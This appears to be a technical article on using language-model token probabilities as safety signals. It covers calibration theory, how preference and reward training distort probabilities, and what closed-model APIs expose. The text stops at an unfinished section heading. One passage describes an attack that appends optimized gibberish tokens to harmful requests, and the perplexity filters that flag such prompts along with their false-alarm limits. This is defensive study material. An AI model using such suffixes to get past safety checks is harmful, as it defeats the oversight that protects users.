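# Token probabilities as safety signals after preference tuning

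## How token probabilities are used as safety signals and how they are scored

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Before it writes each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One model may answer "Paris" with probability 0.98 and another with probability 0.41, and the difference seems to indicate how far to trust the answer. Many safety tools therefore use these probabilities. Some withhold an answer whose probability is too low. Others flag a prompt that the model assigns a very low probability, or turn the probability of the word "unsafe" into a risk score.

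The models that most people use have gone through further training, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. This training tends to make the models' probabilities match their accuracy less closely. How much this matters depends on how the probabilities are used. A rule that declines to answer below 90% is reliable only if answers given a probability of 90% are correct about 90% of the time. But a reviewer who wants to see the most doubtful answers first only needs the probabilities to put the answers in the right order.

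### From logits to a score for a whole answer

At each position the network outputs one real number per vocabulary token, called a logit. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, write the logit of token $y$ after the text $x$ as $L(y;x)$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1 over the vocabulary $V$:

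$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y;x))}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z;x))}$$

If there are only three tokens, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Dividing every logit by 2 before the softmax changes them to about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The divisor is called the temperature. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, and values below 1 sharpen it. Developers use temperature to make sampled text more or less varied, and researchers use it to correct overconfident probabilities.

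An answer usually has many tokens, and a tool has to reduce them to one number. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 give a product of 0.324. Products shrink as answers get longer, whether or not the answers are true, so researchers often average instead. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, take the arithmetic mean, which is 0.775 here. Perplexity averages the logarithms:

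$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The four tokens have a perplexity of 1.33. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token probability 1, and a perplexity of 50 means each token was on average as surprising as a draw from 50 equally likely tokens.

Reducing a response's token probabilities to a single score is easier for multiple-choice questions. Plaut and colleagues search the response for the letter of the chosen option and record the probability of that token, which they call the maximum softmax probability. If they find no option in the response, they record a zero and mark the answer wrong.

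All these scores measure how likely a wording is. A model that is certain of the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris", so each wording scores lower than the model's confidence in the answer. Averaging over tokens also gives "the" as much weight as the one token that contains the date or name. Free-form answers are therefore a harder test of token probabilities than multiple choice.

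### The stages of training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text. Post-training is any further training after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers keep the same next-token objective but train the model on example conversations or worked solutions.

Preference tuning moves a language model towards answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the same kind of comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against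 the starting model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known number or running tests on a program. A released chat model has often gone through all of these stages, so it is hard to tell from the finished model which stage changed its probabilities.

### What each tool assumes

The table covers the tools that read token probabilities directly, the sampling methods that depend on them indirectly, and the candidates for replacing them.

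| Tool | What it reads | What it assumes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention at a fixed threshold | Probability of the answer | Calibration: of the answers with score 0.9, 90% are right | Token probabilities of the answering model |
| Error ranking | The order of the same scores | Right answers tend to score above wrong ones | Token probabilities of the answering model |
| Sampling-based hallucination detector | Several sampled answers to one question | Answers vary when the model is likely to be wrong | Repeated samples; in some versions also token probabilities |
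| Perplexity filter | Perplexity of an incoming prompt | Attack strings stay more surprising than ordinary prompts | Token probabilities for a supplied text, from any scoring model |
| Text detector | Likelihood of a passage | Machine-written text stays more probable than human text | Token probabilities for a supplied text, from any scoring model |
| Data audit | Likelihood of a passage | Training text stays more probable than similar unseen text | Token probabilities for a supplied text, from the audited model |
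| Guard model | Probability of a verdict token such as "unsafe" | The probability rises with the risk and takes useful middle values | Token probabilities of the guard |
| Verbalized confidence | A confidence that the model states in numbers or words | Stated confidence follows accuracy | Text output |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when a user asks whether a proposed answer is correct | The model can judge an answer better than chance | Token probabilities |
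| Probe | Internal activations | A small classifier can find correctness in them, on new kinds of question too | Hidden states and, usually, labelled examples |
| Base-model proxy | The base model's confidence in the post-trained model's answer | The base model stays calibrated on answers that it did not write | Base model weights |

Abstention requires the most from token probabilities. Plaut and colleagues point out that if the probabilities are calibrated, a model that answers only when its probability exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong when it answers, and setting this threshold requires no labeled examples. The operator can also calculate the best threshold from the penalty for an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. Answering at probability $p$ earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which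 is positive when $p > c/(1+c)$. The threshold is one half for $c=1$ and two thirds for $c=2$. These thresholds can fail when the model is overconfident. If its answers at 0.8 are right only half the time, the rule for $c=2$ accepts answers that lose points on average.

Labeled questions can be used to avoid this problem. Plaut and colleagues used the same scoring scheme but chose the threshold using 20 random questions with known answers. A threshold fitted this way can work even if the probabilities don't match how often the answers are right, as long as most right answers get higher probabilities than most wrong ones, both on those 20 questions and on similar ones. An operator who moves the system to a new subject will probably need to refit the threshold.

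Sampling-based detectors rely on variety among a model's answers. The operator asks the same question ten times, for example, and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Groups of five, three and two answers give an entropy of 1.03, while ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether they are right or wrong. The method therefore works only if a model gives varied answers when it lacks the fact. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions for which all samples fall into one group. It limits how well such a detector can perform, because the detector gives all these questions the same score.

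*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested perplexity filters against an attack that appends 20 optimized tokens to a harmful request to make a chat model comply. The appended tokens usually look like gibberish, and so have high perplexity. The filter averages the negative log probability over the whole prompt and rejects the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. A second version checks ten tokens at a time, so that a short stretch of gibberish isn't averaged out by a long fluent prompt. The team set the threshold at the highest value reached by any harmful request in their test set without the attack.

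Across five small chat models, the ten-token filter flagged about 9% of normal instructions on average, ranging from 2.5% with ChatGLM as the scoring model to 16% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues judged that dropping so many harmless queries would be untenable, and saw more promise in sending flagged prompts on to other defences. Because the false-alarm rate varied so much between models on the same kind of text, a threshold has to be set for the particular model that computes the perplexity, and further training of that model can shift it.

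Data audits and text detectors rely on a similar gap. To find out whether a copyrighted book or a benchmark was in the training data, an auditor checks whether the model gives passages from it a higher probability than comparable text that cannot have been in that data. A detector of machine-written text looks for passages that are too predictable for a human author. Both tools depend on the difference in probability between two kinds of text, not on the absolute accuracy of the probabilities. They fail if training raises or lowers the two probabilities by different amounts and closes the gap.

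A guard model is a language model that labels a prompt or an answer, for instance as "safe" or "unsafe". Its score is the probability of the "unsafe" token, often rescaled so that the probabilities of the two labels sum to 1. A children's service might block anything scoring 0.2 or higher, while a security firm might set the threshold at 0.9. Their filters will differ only if some inputs score between those thresholds. A guard that scores nearly every input at 0.001 or 0.999 may classify well, but it will give both operators almost the same filter.

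### Calibration and ranking are different measurements

Tan and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows: among all answers with confidence $q$, the share of right answers is $q$. The usual measure of the departure from it is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

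$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is computed without bins, as the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. For a confidence score, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing is expected to score 0.5. Filters and guards have to run at one chosen threshold, and a good AUROC can hide poor performance at the strict thresholds that operators need, so researchers often also report the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

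Two hypothetical models show that a model can do well on ranking and poorly on calibration, or the reverse. Each answers half of its questions correctly. The overconfident model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. With ten equal-width bins, all answers fall in the top bin, which runs from 0.9 to 1.0, including 0.9. Mean confidence there is 0.925 and accuracy is 0.5, so ECE is 0.425. The uninformative model assigns 0.5 to every answer. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so ECE is 0, but every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

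| Invented model | AUROC | ECE, ten equal-width bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident: 0.95 if right, 0.90 if wrong | 1.0 | 0.425 | 0.406 |
| Uninformative: always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident, after temperature scaling | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.245 |

The uninformative model scores better than the overconfident one on both ECE and Brier score, even though a threshold of 0.92 on the overconfident model's probabilities perfectly separates its errors from its correct answers. A calibration result alone therefore cannot show whether a probability is still useful as a warning.

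The last row shows the standard fix, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number chosen to make the correct outcomes in a set of labelled examples as probable as possible. If the invented questions have two options each, the best temperature for the overconfident model is about 9, which lowers its scores to 0.58 and 0.56. This removes most of the calibration error and keeps the scores in the same order. With more than two options, the order can change somewhat between questions, because each probability also depends on the logits of the losing options. Temperature scaling does nothing for the uninformative model, because there is no difference between its logits to scale.

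ECE also depends on how answers are binned. Tan and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Plaut and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Switching from the first scheme to the second puts the overconfident model's right and wrong answers in separate bins and raises its ECE from 0.425 to 0.475. Small differences in ECE between papers may therefore come only from the choice of bins.

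### What closed models expose in late 2026

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute every signal in the table of tools if the developer has also published the base version, which some developers don't do. Both base-model proxies in *BaseCal*, for example, need the base weights at some point. One runs the finished answer through the base model and averages the token probabilities. The other maps the chat model's hidden states onto those of the base model, then applies the base model's output layer.

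Users of a closed model can see token probabilities only if the provider's API returns them, usually in a field called "logprobs" (log probabilities). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all restricted or omitted this field for at least some of their recent models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without log probabilities or a user-set temperature, according to its *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", so that the model replies without first generating reasoning text for itself. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Developers can therefore read token probabilities only from a model that answers without reasoning, and calibration measured in that mode may not hold for the same model when it reasons. Even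 if they had access after reasoning, the final answer's probability would be harder to interpret, because it is conditional on a long text that may already have settled the answer.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, describes an endpoint that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The endpoint ignores requests for log probabilities and returns the field empty. It gives only one answer per request, and for Claude 4.7 and later models it rejects temperatures below 1 and caps higher values at 1. Sampling-based detectors can still work, but they need one full request per sample and cannot control how varied the samples are.

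Google announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, 2025). Users later reported in a forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to reject requests for them. In another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log probabilities but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not, and someone replied that this was intended for all 3.X models. It is less clear whether Gemini 4 models support them. Google made three of these models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, generally available in November 2026, but their entries in the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) do not mention log probabilities. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still includes the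 field, with up to 20 alternatives per token, but does not list the models that support it.

That field is also limited to the tokens that the model generates, whereas a perplexity filter or a data audit has to score text that someone else supplies. For the filter, any small open-weight model can compute the perplexity of a prompt before it reaches a closed model, and an open guard model can screen the same traffic. Probes and base-model proxies can't be replaced this way, because they need the weights of the closed models, which the three companies do not release. Outsiders who want a confidence for a closed model's own answer can, in most cases, only sample the model repeatedly or ask it how confident it is. A data audit has even fewer options, because it needs the likelihoods that the suspected model itself assigns to the text.

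## Theory: why pretraining produces calibrated probabilities and reward training need not

Pretraining scores a base model on the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the training text, and its usual name is cross-entropy. Suppose that "Paris" follows a certain kind of sentence 70% of the time, "Lyon" follows it 30% of the time, and nothing in the earlier text helps to tell the two cases apart. A model that gives "Paris" probability $q$ and "Lyon" the rest has an average loss of

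$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

The average loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. It rises to 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99, because every "Lyon" then adds a large loss. Too little confidence also raises it, to 0.69 at 0.5. Statisticians call a loss proper if the true probability minimizes its average, as it does for both this loss and the Brier score.

Now suppose that training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. A model that samples its answer from the same probabilities earns $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$ points on average. This is a straight line that rises with $q$, so the model earns the most at $q = 1$, where it averages 0.70 points, compared with 0.58 at the calibrated value of 0.7. At $q = 1$ it answers "Paris" with full confidence but is right only 70% of the time. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among listed options, makes the same point that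 a reward of this kind improves the answer but does not account for the probability.

### Calibration without a perfect model

The argument from proper losses shows only that the best possible predictor is calibrated, and no real language model is the best possible predictor. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. It draws one class evenly from the interval between −3 and 1 and the other evenly from the interval between −1 and 3, then fits a logistic regression, which can only produce an S-shaped curve. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The fitted curve has the lowest cross-entropy of any logistic regression but is still severely miscalibrated, even though a logistic regression that always predicts 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated.

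Błasiok and colleagues therefore replace the global condition with a local one, which considers only relabelings of a finished predictor's outputs, such as changing every 0.7 to 0.6. A predictor is calibrated exactly when no relabeling would lower a proper loss, even if it is weak in other ways. When a calibrated predictor outputs 0.7, the outcome occurs 70% of the time, so 0.7 is already the best number for those cases. If a predictor is not calibrated, replacing each output with the observed frequency lowers the loss. Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version that allows only smooth relabelings, which a few extra network layers could carry out.

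Błasiok and colleagues have only heuristic arguments that trained networks satisfy the condition. A large network could have learned such a simple correction during training, so a well-trained one probably has little left to gain from it. But the condition concerns the loss on new data. An earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, which drove the training loss far below the loss on new images, and they were poorly calibrated. A language model that sees most of its training text only once has nearly the same loss on that text and new text. By this reasoning, supervised fine-tuning is less certain to produce calibrated probabilities than pretraining because, although it uses the same loss, developers often run it several times over a small set of examples.

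Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a similar conclusion about whole texts with a short calculation. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of these texts by a factor $s$ and renormalize. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to $s$, at $s = 1$, is the total probability the model gives to $A$ minus the true share of texts in $A$. If the two differ, a slight rescaling would lower the loss, so training that can make such an adjustment should remove the difference. This is a weak form of calibration because it compares only totals at a single threshold, and even a model that gives every text the same probability satisfies it.

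### From tokens to meanings

These results apply well to multiple-choice questions, where a single token is the whole answer. The answer to an open question can be worded in several ways, and calibration on each token does not show how confident a model is in the answer across those wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of when calibration extends from tokens to meanings.

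The definition starts with a function $B$ that sorts every possible answer to a question into groups. In the main case, each group contains all the wordings of one answer. The model's confidence $v$ is the total probability of its most probable group. An experimenter can estimate it by sampling many answers at temperature 1 and counting how many fall in each group. The model is calibrated with respect to $B$ if the most probable group contains the true answer for a fraction $v$ of the questions with confidence $v$. The definition works for any grouping, so a model may be calibrated on the meaning of its answers but miscalibrated on their length, for example.

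Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording in its top group by 0.643 and renormalizing lowers its confidence to 60%. This would reduce cross-entropy by about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues describe such reductions as easy wins that pretraining should not leave unused.

Their first theorem makes the link exact. They consider every correction that multiplies the top group's probabilities by $e^{\tau(v)}$, where $\tau$ may be any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1. When the correction is small, the loss changes at a rate of

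$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(v)\,\bigl(v - \mathbb{1}[\text{the true answer is in the top group}]\bigr)\bigr]$$

where the indicator is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a calibrated model, the bracketed difference averages to zero at every confidence level, so the rate is zero whatever $\tau$ is. Conversely, if the difference averages to something else at some level, a $\tau$ that acts on that level lowers the loss. Because the loss is convex in these corrections, a rate of zero also means that no larger correction helps. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence in full, for any model and any grouping, together with an approximate version for models that are nearly calibrated.

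The theorem does not show that a real base model has made all these corrections. The argument assumes that the model has already learned, during pretraining, any correction that is easy for it to learn. A related but weaker result has been proved about minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks, but no such proof exists for the training of actual language models.

It remains to say which corrections are easy. A language model cannot adjust the probability of a whole group directly, because it writes one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the corrected model multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

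$$1 + \bigl(e^{\tau(v)} - 1\bigr)\,g$$

and renormalizes. Here $g$ is the chance that the answer will end up in the top group if that token comes next. In the example above, $e^{\tau(v)}$ is 0.643. If the model's top answer is "Paris", then "Paris" as a first token has $g = 1$ and gets a factor of 0.643. "Rome" has $g = 0$ and keeps a factor of 1. The word "The", which could begin a sentence with either answer, has $g = 0.7$ and gets 0.75. After renormalization, "Paris" loses a seventh of its probability, "Rome" gains a third, and "The" stays where it was, so that the correction waits until the sentence reaches the name.

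The formula is simple, but it needs $v$ and $g$ as inputs. To apply it, a network must predict how its own answer will probably turn out, before the first token and at every later one. This requires only the distribution of its own answers, not the right answer. The theorem shows that a small circuit could compute the correction from these quantities, but not that gradient descent would find that circuit, so this step too is proved only in a weaker form.

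Nakkiran and colleagues propose as a heuristic that a base model will be calibrated on meanings if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. To test this condition, they added small adapters, each with a few trainable weights, to frozen Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. They trained each adapter to reproduce the original model's distribution of final answers to school mathematics questions without writing anything else first. Across 15 combinations of model and answer style, models whose answer distribution was easy to learn also tended to have low calibration error. This supports the proposed mechanism, but 15 points from one model family and one dataset can't rule out that a third factor, such as how hard the task is for the model, drives both.

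### Three predictions

The theory yields three predictions, which Nakkiran and colleagues checked in more than 650 evaluations. The most surprising is that base models should be calibrated on the meaning of their answers when they answer directly, even though nobody trained them for this. The length of the wording and the size of the model should make little difference, as long as the model can predict its answer before giving it.

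Reinforcement learning and DPO can break this calibration because they no longer minimize cross-entropy. The abstract of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses the stronger phrase "systematically breaks", which describes the experiments. For these methods, the theory no longer gives a reason to expect calibration, but Nakkiran and colleagues write that it does not rule it out. Supervised fine-tuning still minimizes cross-entropy, so the theory gives a reason to expect calibration after it, as after pretraining.

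The remaining prediction concerns chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually cannot predict its final answer until it has done the working. This makes $v$ and $g$ difficult to compute at the start, so the mechanism fails even in a base model with no reward training. This affects how to interpret later evidence, because comparing a base model that answers directly with a tuned model that reasons first changes both the training and the use of chain-of-thought.

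A model can be underconfident when it uses chain-of-thought. If 30 of 50 sampled solutions to an arithmetic problem end in the same number, the model's confidence in that number is 60%, but answers with that share may be right almost every time. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in base models on school mathematics, where the most common answer was nearly always right but its share of the samples was well below 100%. An operator who used the share as the probability that an answer is right would reject many correct answers.

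### Reward training without a penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing expected reward alone penalizes any probability on an answer with less than the highest reward. If a single answer has the highest reward, the optimal model gives it a probability of 1. They call this distribution collapse and argue that better exploration or a better reward would not prevent it, because the objective gives no reward for keeping probability on other answers.

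When a checker gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, many differently worded solutions may share the top reward. As Korbak and colleagues state, an optimal model may spread its probability over all the answers that tie for the highest reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in stating that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. Its proof shows only that such a model is among the best. The difference hardly matters for the confidence in a meaning, since wrong answers get no probability in either case.

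On the training questions, full confidence in the right answer is perfectly calibrated. Training harms calibration on questions where the model cannot tell which answer is right, as with "Paris" and "Lyon", and on new questions. Ma and colleagues argue that the extreme preference carries over to inputs close to the training questions because a network's outputs change smoothly with its inputs. But a small change to a question can abruptly change which answer is correct. If altering one number in a problem changes its solution, the model may still produce the old one with a probability near 1.

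### The optimum with a penalty

The usual RLHF penalty for moving far from the starting model changes this result. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of the answer $y$ before reward training, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

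The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for this constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the logarithm shows that it equals $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, leads to

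$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model's answers, gives this derivation and adds that the objective is strictly concave, so the optimum is unique. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that DPO builds on the same form. The formula applies to both RLHF and RLVR because they differ here only in where $r$ comes from, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains.

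For two answers $a$ and $b$, the constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

At its optimum, reward training therefore shifts the log-odds by the reward gap divided by $\beta$, whereas temperature scaling divides them by a constant. This difference determines what an operator can repair after training.

### A worked example

Suppose a calibrated starting model answers two questions, each with two possible single-token answers. It splits its probability 60/40 on one question and 90/10 on the other. On both questions, the more probable answer has a reward 0.2 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The log-odds of that answer then rise by $0.2/0.1 = 2$, which multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Odds of 1.5 become 11.1, so 60/40 turns into about 92/8. Odds of 9 become 66.5, so 90/10 turns into about 98.5/1.5.

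The temperature that restores the original split is the new log-odds divided by the old, which is $2.41/0.41 \approx 5.9$ for the 60/40 question and $4.20/2.20 \approx 1.9$ for the 90/10 question. No single temperature restores both splits, since 5.9 would lower the 90% answer to 67% and 1.9 would leave the 60% answer at 78%. But the 90/10 question still has the higher confidence, so a tool that only ranks answers is unaffected, and a threshold refitted on labeled questions would still work.

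The order survives because both questions have the same reward gap. Real reward gaps differ between questions. Suppose the gap is 0.3 on the 60/40 question, perhaps because raters like a fluent answer to it, and 0.05 on the 90/10 question. The shifts are now 3 and 0.5. The 60/40 question rises to 96.8% and the 90/10 question to 93.7%, so the less reliable answer ranks higher. With these starting probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the order reverses whenever the gap on the 60/40 question exceeds the other gap by more than 0.18. A single temperature cannot undo the reversal, because with two options per question it always keeps the order of the scores.

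| Starting split | Reward gap | Split after training | Temperature that restores the start | Chance that ten samples all agree, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.2 | 91.7/8.3 | 5.9 | 0.6%, 42% |
| 90/10 | 0.2 | 98.5/1.5 | 1.9 | 35%, 86% |
| 60/40 | 0.3 | 96.8/3.2 | 8.4 | 0.6%, 72% |
| 90/10 | 0.05 | 93.7/6.3 | 1.2 | 35%, 52% |

The last column of the table is relevant to detectors that sample several answers. Before reward training, ten samples on the 60/40 question almost never all agree. Afterwards, all ten agree 42% of the time with a gap of 0.2 and 72% of the time with a gap of 0.3. So a ranking that is still present in the probabilities can be undetectable in a small set of samples.

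A reward can have this effect even if it is unrelated to facts. Suppose a model divides its probability equally between two answers, and raters score replies in full sentences 0.2 higher. If full sentences make up half of the first answer's probability but only a tenth of the second's, the optimal model gives the first answer 72% and the second 28%. Summing over wordings, as Nakkiran and colleagues do to compute confidence, does not remove the distortion, because the reward has changed the totals.

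Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. On this reading, multiplying the odds by 7.4 is correct, and so harmless, only if the reward reflects information that really is 7.4 times as likely when the favored answer is true. Nothing in training enforces that condition. Developers choose $\beta$ to limit how far the model drifts, and halving it squares the factor without adding any information. When the reward comes from human preferences, a departure from the condition can be visible by comparing the model with the raters' choices in the training data. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case, preference collapse, in which a tuned model favors an answer more strongly than the raters did.

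Automatic checks produce much larger shifts. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and $\beta$ still at 0.1, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A right answer that began at 1% would reach 99.6%. Right answers keep their probabilities relative to one another. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress that if the starting model gave one correct solution a much lower probability than another, lowering $\beta$ does not change the ratio between them. They conclude that the loss of variety often follows from the objective itself and would remain even with perfect optimization.

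The formula assumes that training can set the distribution for each prompt separately and that it runs until no further improvement is possible. Real networks share their weights across all prompts, and developers stop training earlier. Some developers also drop the penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains its reasoning models without it, following other recent work. The earlier example therefore shows how reward training can distort probabilities, but only measurement can show how much it does so in a given model.

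### Rewards that favor calibration

Reward training is compatible with calibration if the reward takes the probability into account. *SanSi* shows how little this may require. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability that the model gave to the option it chose. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.1, and a wrong answer at 0.9 loses 0.9. To see the effect, let $p_k$ be the probability of option $k$ and $d_k$ its target probability. The average push on the model's parameters, with the subtracted probability held fixed, is

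$$\sum_k (d_k - p_k)\,\nabla p_k = -\nabla\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - d_k)^2$$

so each step lowers half the Brier score, up to a constant factor. The subtraction has turned a reward that ignores the probabilities into a proper loss. In three pairs of training runs, *SanSi* reports an ECE of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 with this reward, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 with supervised training, at similar accuracy. Three runs of one model are a small sample, but they contradict any claim that reinforcement learning must damage calibration.

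Damani and colleagues prove a comparable result for a confidence $q$ that the model writes after its answer. They subtract the squared error of $q$ from the reward for correctness. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Because this increases with $p$, the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper loss, but it can favor a wrong answer. With that penalty, an answer with a 0.5 chance of being right and an honest report of 0.5 has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer with a report of 0 gets 0. The guarantee covers only the stated confidence, not the token probabilities of the answer.

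*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) targets the distribution of sampled answers, which is closer to the confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues define. Its method rewards a right answer for agreeing with the other samples for the same question and a wrong answer for disagreeing with them. Average ECE across four datasets fell by up to 57% compared with the base model. Combining accuracy and calibration in one reward may reduce accuracy, because the two aims can push an overconfident model's parameters in opposing directions, as Ma and colleagues argue.

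### Where pretraining gives no guarantee

Cross-entropy calibrates a model to its training text, and that text can be wrong. If 70% of the documents on a subject repeat a myth, the loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore do not apply their theory to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Strictly, the theory applies only to the distribution the model trained on. They extend it to separate test sets by assuming that the pretraining data are broad enough to contain similar questions and that the model can easily identify the kind of question. Neither assumption is safe for a prompt that an attacker has designed to look unlike ordinary text.

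The theory also covers only the model's most probable answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers at once would require a family of corrections too large for a model to learn from samples. So a base model's 70% probability for "Paris" may be reliable even if the way it divides the other 30% is not.

Long texts are a further exception. Cao (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compares the entropy of a model's generated text with the model's average loss on human text. The two should match, but the entropy per token rises as the generated text grows longer, and quality falls. In models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, errors accumulated at a similar rate regardless of size. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already proposed a correction that multiplies each text's probability by an exponential factor and renormalizes,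 which improves both the match and the model's loss. But this factor applies to whole texts, so a model that writes token by token must predict the rest of the text to use it. Cao proves that a model can in principle lower the entropy without raising the loss, given some way to predict the entropy of future text. As with chain-of-thought, the model has to predict its own output, which is much harder for a long text than for a one-word answer.

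## Before-and-after comparisons: how much calibration post-training removes, and at which stage

Researchers can test these predictions directly by asking a base model and its post-trained version the same questions and comparing each model's confidence with its accuracy. This comparison shows how much calibration post-training removed, but not which stage removed it. To find the stage, researchers need checkpoints that the developer saved between stages, or they have to run the stages themselves.

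### The GPT-4 plot

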